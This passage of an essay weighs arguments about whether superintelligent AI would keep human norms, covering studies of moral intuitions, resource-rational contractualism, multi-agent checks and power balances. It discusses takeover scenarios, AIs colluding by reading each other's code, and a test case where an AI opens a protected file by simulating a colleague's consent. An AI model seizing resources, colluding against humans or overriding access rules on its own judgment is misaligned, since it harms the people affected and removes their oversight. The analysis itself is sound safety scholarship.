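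Someone who accepts premise 4, that a capable agent uses the best available solutions, could make the same mistake. A decent person thinks of promises and fair division long before thinking of sterilizing the other side, but a superintelligence might consider all three. One reader of the essay pointed out that people short of resources have often enslaved their neighbours, and accused Yudkowsky of projecting his own decency onto humanity. Yudkowsky replied that he had never said no human would think of cannibalism, only that these biologists hadn't. He added that the outlook people project is usually that of the rich world.

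In a reply to Steven Pinker's 2012 essay *The False Allure of Group Selection*, the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby describes how biologists once treated almost any good effect in nature as a purpose, as if plants produced oxygen so that animals could breathe. Protection of the weak may have been a side effect of human norms, as oxygen is a side effect of photosynthesis. The strong may have kept the rules because they needed one another, and weaker people benefited from the resulting order. If so, superintelligences could keep such rules among themselves without protecting us.

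Projection is a problem for only part of the argument, though. The payoff calculations assume only that an agent wants something and could lose it. Hutchins's paperclip maker changes its code because the others would otherwise destroy it, which requires no human feelings. In the discussion of his essay, Yudkowsky wrote that a paperclip maximizer and a cheesecake maximizer might negotiate, but "would still prefer the other dead", so they would be complying with the truce without endorsing it. Projection is a much more serious problem for the claim that a superintelligence would endorse human norms, because the pride and shame that lead people to value those norms may be unique to human brains.

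The objection about changed conditions is more damaging to the whole argument, because it applies even to an agent with an entirely human mind.

### Whether people expect clever machines to be good

Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, tested how readily people infer goodness from intelligence. They ran nine studies with nearly 4,000 people in Britain, and registered their plans in advance. In five of the studies, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, and were told that experts had found its or his intelligence to be either extremely high or very low. Participants expected both OmegaAI and Tom to be more moral when described as extremely intelligent.

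A more intelligent agent might well understand morality better without caring more about it. In later studies, researchers therefore asked participants separately about moral competence, such as predicting which actions would have bad outcomes, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. They also defined "intelligence" for participants as only skill at achieving one's goals, whatever those were. In one of these studies, 362 people rated an agent of low intelligence on scales from 1 to 7, read that a breakthrough had made it superhumanly intelligent, and rated it again. The table gives the average changes implied by the researchers' statistical model.

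| Rating | Change for Tom | Change for OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 (not significant) | +2.0 |
| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 |

People expected greater intelligence to make both the AI and Tom care more about others, with an increase about twice as large for the AI. The fall in perceived danger is weak evidence, because greater intelligence made AI seem more dangerous in four of the nine studies and less dangerous in only two.

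Myers and Everett call this a "moral illusion" of intelligence. The studies measured what people believe, not what intelligent machines are like, so they can't show that the belief is an illusion. But they do show that people form this belief easily, even when they have just read that intelligence means only skill at getting what one wants. An argument for a moral superintelligence may seem plausible partly because of this tendency.

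The pattern also doesn't match the argument's reasoning. Myers and Everett observe that, because humans depend on cooperation, we should expect people to link intelligence with morality more closely in humans than in machines, but two of their studies found the opposite. This may be partly because people credited the human with more concern for others at the start, which left less room for improvement. In the last study, which asked directly how much the agent would change, people expected about the same moral improvement in the human and the machine.

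Present AI models tend to match human moral judgements better as they become more capable. Myers and Everett attribute this largely to developers' safety training, so people who expect smarter machines to be more moral may be right about today's models but wrong about the reason. If people conclude that intelligence alone makes machines good, they may put less pressure on developers to continue that training.

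These results give reason to distrust the intuition, but they are not evidence of wishful thinking. To find such evidence, researchers would need to test whether the people who most want machines to be good are also the most likely to expect them to be.

### Whether pessimists do the same

Pessimists can have bad motives for their beliefs too. Some people enjoy being the first to see a disaster coming, and some earn a living by warning about it. Like wishful thinking, these motives would be a fault in the believer, but the argument would still need an answer. Popular intuition can also favour pessimists. A 2022 study by Koverola and colleagues, cited by Myers and Everett, found that people associate superhuman intelligence with immorality when a human gains it through brain technology. Intuitions about superhuman minds evidently depend heavily on the kind of mind people imagine.

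Pessimists might also be projecting a desire to dominate others, which is common among primates but which a machine need not have. But the pessimists' main argument doesn't depend on that desire. The indifferent agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's proof takes people's resources because those resources are useful to it, without wanting to rule anybody.

The charge that pessimists choose their precedents selectively is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the treaties that European powers broke with Native Americans, but strong countries have also left weak neighbours alone. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and is still independent. India forbids outsiders to visit North Sentinel Island, though its few inhabitants could not hold off a police force. Optimists can be just as selective if they mention only the abolition of slavery. A fairer test would start with a list of encounters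 between strong and weak peoples, compiled by someone who didn't know how they ended. Even then, all the encounters would be between humans, which weakens the evidence from conquest as much as the evidence from cooperation.

However, the two sides don't need equally strong evidence. To argue that a superintelligence *might* destroy us, someone only has to show that conquest is a realistic possibility. If one such encounter in five had ended in conquest, people would have good reason to be very careful about an encounter they could not survive losing. But a few conquests would not be nearly enough to show that a superintelligence would *almost certainly* destroy us.

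### Prediction and proposal

The argument can be read as a prediction that a superintelligence would keep norms of compromise and cooperation however people built it, or as a proposal that people build AI systems, and the institutions around them, so that those norms keep working. The prediction requires a superintelligence to have rivals and to include humans in its norms, while the proposal requires only that people could bring this about, which is also the aim of giving AIs legal rights.

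Hoping for an outcome is much less of a fault when proposing how to bring it about. A reader of *Anthropomorphic Optimism* was terrified by the idea that everyone is biased towards optimism, and Yudkowsky answered, "And yet somehow, bridges stay up." Engineers want their bridges to stand, but they still calculate the loads. Similarly, people who propose ways to make cooperation last can hope that it will, provided they also work out what could make it fail.

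### Approximating an agreement

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose a method for AI systems whose decisions affect people with conflicting aims. "Resource-rational" means making the best use of limited time, money and computing power.

1. The ideal decision is the one that everyone affected would agree to if they could bargain with full information and unlimited time. Each party must do better than it would without the agreement, and nobody may deceive, manipulate or coerce the others.
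2. People can rarely hold such a negotiation, so the AI needs cheaper ways to approximate its result.
3. It can simplify the process by simulating a negotiation or reusing the result of an old one.
4. It can simplify the content by settling many cases at once, either with a rule or with fixed weights for each person's welfare.
5. It chooses the method with the greatest expected benefit after subtracting the cost of using it.

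Steps 3 and 4 together give nine methods.

| | Negotiate | Simulate a negotiation | Reuse an old result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A single case** | Bring the affected people together | Predict what they would agree to | Follow a precedent |
| **Weights for welfare** | Let a public health body set priorities | Predict how much people would think an action values them | Use standard weights, such as equal ones |
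| **A rule** | Let a legislature pass a law | Ask what would happen if everyone acted this way | Apply an existing rule |

In one test case, an AI needs a protected file on a shared drive but can't contact the colleague who controls it. The usual rule is to leave the file alone. A simulated negotiation might suggest that the colleague would gladly give permission, because opening the file would benefit everyone involved.

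For step 5, Levine and colleagues suggest measuring the benefit by Nash's product of the parties' gains. Suppose that following the rule gives two people a gain of 2 each, so the product is 4. The effort of following the rule reduces this benefit by 1, leaving 3. Simulating a negotiation takes more effort, which reduces the benefit by 6. In an ordinary case, simulating leads to the same result as the rule. In an unusual case, it leads to an arrangement with gains of 4 and 5, so the product is 20. If *p* is the chance that the case is unusual, simulating is worth 4 + 16*p* − 6, which is more than 3 when *p* is above about 0.31.

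This formula has a flaw. Changing the units of one person's utility doesn't affect which outcome has the largest Nash product, but it can change the AI's decision once the AI subtracts a cost. If one person's utility were measured in units a tenth of the size, both products would be ten times as large, and simulating would be worthwhile whenever *p* was above about 0.03. The researchers present the formula as only one way of stating their idea.

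The researchers tested the approach by giving four language models 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In half of them the right answer was to follow a familiar rule, and in the other half breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to follow rules wrote little but did badly on the second half. Models told to simulate a negotiation got nearly every case right but wrote the most. Models that first chose between the two methods fell in between. The researchers wrote the cases themselves and based the correct answers on their own theory, so the results show that models can apply the theory but don't show that it is right.

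The method is a promising answer to the worry that old norms may fail in new conditions, because an AI that treats a rule as the result of an earlier bargain can reconsider it when circumstances change. For example, if a town bans noise after 10 p.m. but every neighbour agrees to a late party on New Year's Eve, the AI can recognise an exception.

But reconsidering a rule could also hurt people after a shift in power. Despite its name, the theory is close to contractarianism here, because it measures each party's gain against what that party would have without cooperation. If a superintelligence no longer needed people and worked out the bargain again, it might owe them almost nothing. Levine and colleagues mostly consider AIs that decide between humans, where this problem is less severe. They note that much of their account could also work with Scanlon's test, which would protect people better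 if the AI cared about justifying its conduct to them.

### Many agents that restrain one another

The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* relies less on how any one AI makes decisions. The institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced technology, argues that civilisation already works like a superintelligence because it combines the knowledge of many people and institutions. In the institute's view, civilisation mostly serves people's interests without requiring them to agree about what is good, since they can deal with one another whenever both sides expect to gain. The institute therefore recommends bringing many AIs with different goals into this system instead of trying to build one supreme AI with the right goals. An AI that was only a small part of the system would benefit from everyone else's work, and the others could resist if it attacked.

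Trying to build a supreme AI would be dangerous even if nobody succeeded. A country with nuclear weapons might attack a rival it believed was about to succeed, whether or not the belief was true.

The Foresight Institute takes the United States Constitution as a precedent. The framers limited the powers of officials and set institutions against one another because they cared more about preventing tyranny than about creating an ideal government. The Constitution is encouraging evidence that such a system can last, but it also protected slavery for more than seventy years, and enslaved people had no vote in the institutions that restrained one another. A system of checks among AIs might similarly protect only the AIs.

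The institute acknowledges that voluntary cooperation could break down if one agent became nearly as large as the rest of the world. Suppose there are ten superintelligences, each with a strength of 10. If one attacks people, the other nine can oppose it with a combined strength of 90. If the attacker grows to 100 first, the others can't stop it. Equal strength also doesn't protect people if all ten would rather divide people's land among themselves.

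The Foresight Institute also warns that AIs might cooperate better with one another than with humans, because they could make binding commitments by reading each other's code. It suggests that people strengthen their position, perhaps by working closely with AI or by enhancing themselves with biotechnology. Working with AI would help only as long as a human and an AI together could do more than the AI alone.

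### Where the balance would come from

Contracts, courts and constitutions can restrain an agent only if others are strong enough to make it comply. A law might forbid any AI to become too powerful, but nobody could enforce it against an AI that was already too powerful. These arrangements therefore seem to depend on a balance of power that they can't create.

The best reply is that a balance of power already exists. People still own the computers and supply the electricity, and no company or AI can yet overpower everyone else. People could use this position to make rules that slow the concentration of power, and the balance those rules preserved could help enforce later rules. They would have to start before any agent got too far ahead.

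Power also depends on who is willing to obey. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, sets a few absolute limits. One is that Claude must never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Anthropic says that people trying to seize power illegitimately have always needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that AI could make those people unnecessary. It therefore wants Claude to act as one of these "many hands" and refuse, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

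If a plot needs 20 officials and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, at least one will refuse about 88% of the time. If they are replaced by 20 copies of one AI that also has a 10% chance of refusing, and the copies always make the same decision, the chance of a refusal falls to 10%. Using several different models would make the AIs' decisions more independent. If training made a single model refuse 99% of the time, its identical copies would be a better safeguard than the officials.

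Training may not be the only way to secure an AI's cooperation. In *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, the blogger Zvi reads Claude's constitution as partly a negotiation, in which Anthropic tries to act so that Claude will want to cooperate. He notes that AIs can observe how their developers behave and respond accordingly. This gives developers a good reason to treat AIs fairly now, but a superintelligence that no longer needed anything from people would have less reason to reward fair treatment.

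Anthropic admits that it has no full solution to the danger that AI will give some people unchecked military and economic power. A superintelligence that could do the work of every soldier and official would not need anyone to obey it. People could not stop it from taking power by refusing to help, so it would have to hold back because it valued restraint for its own sake.
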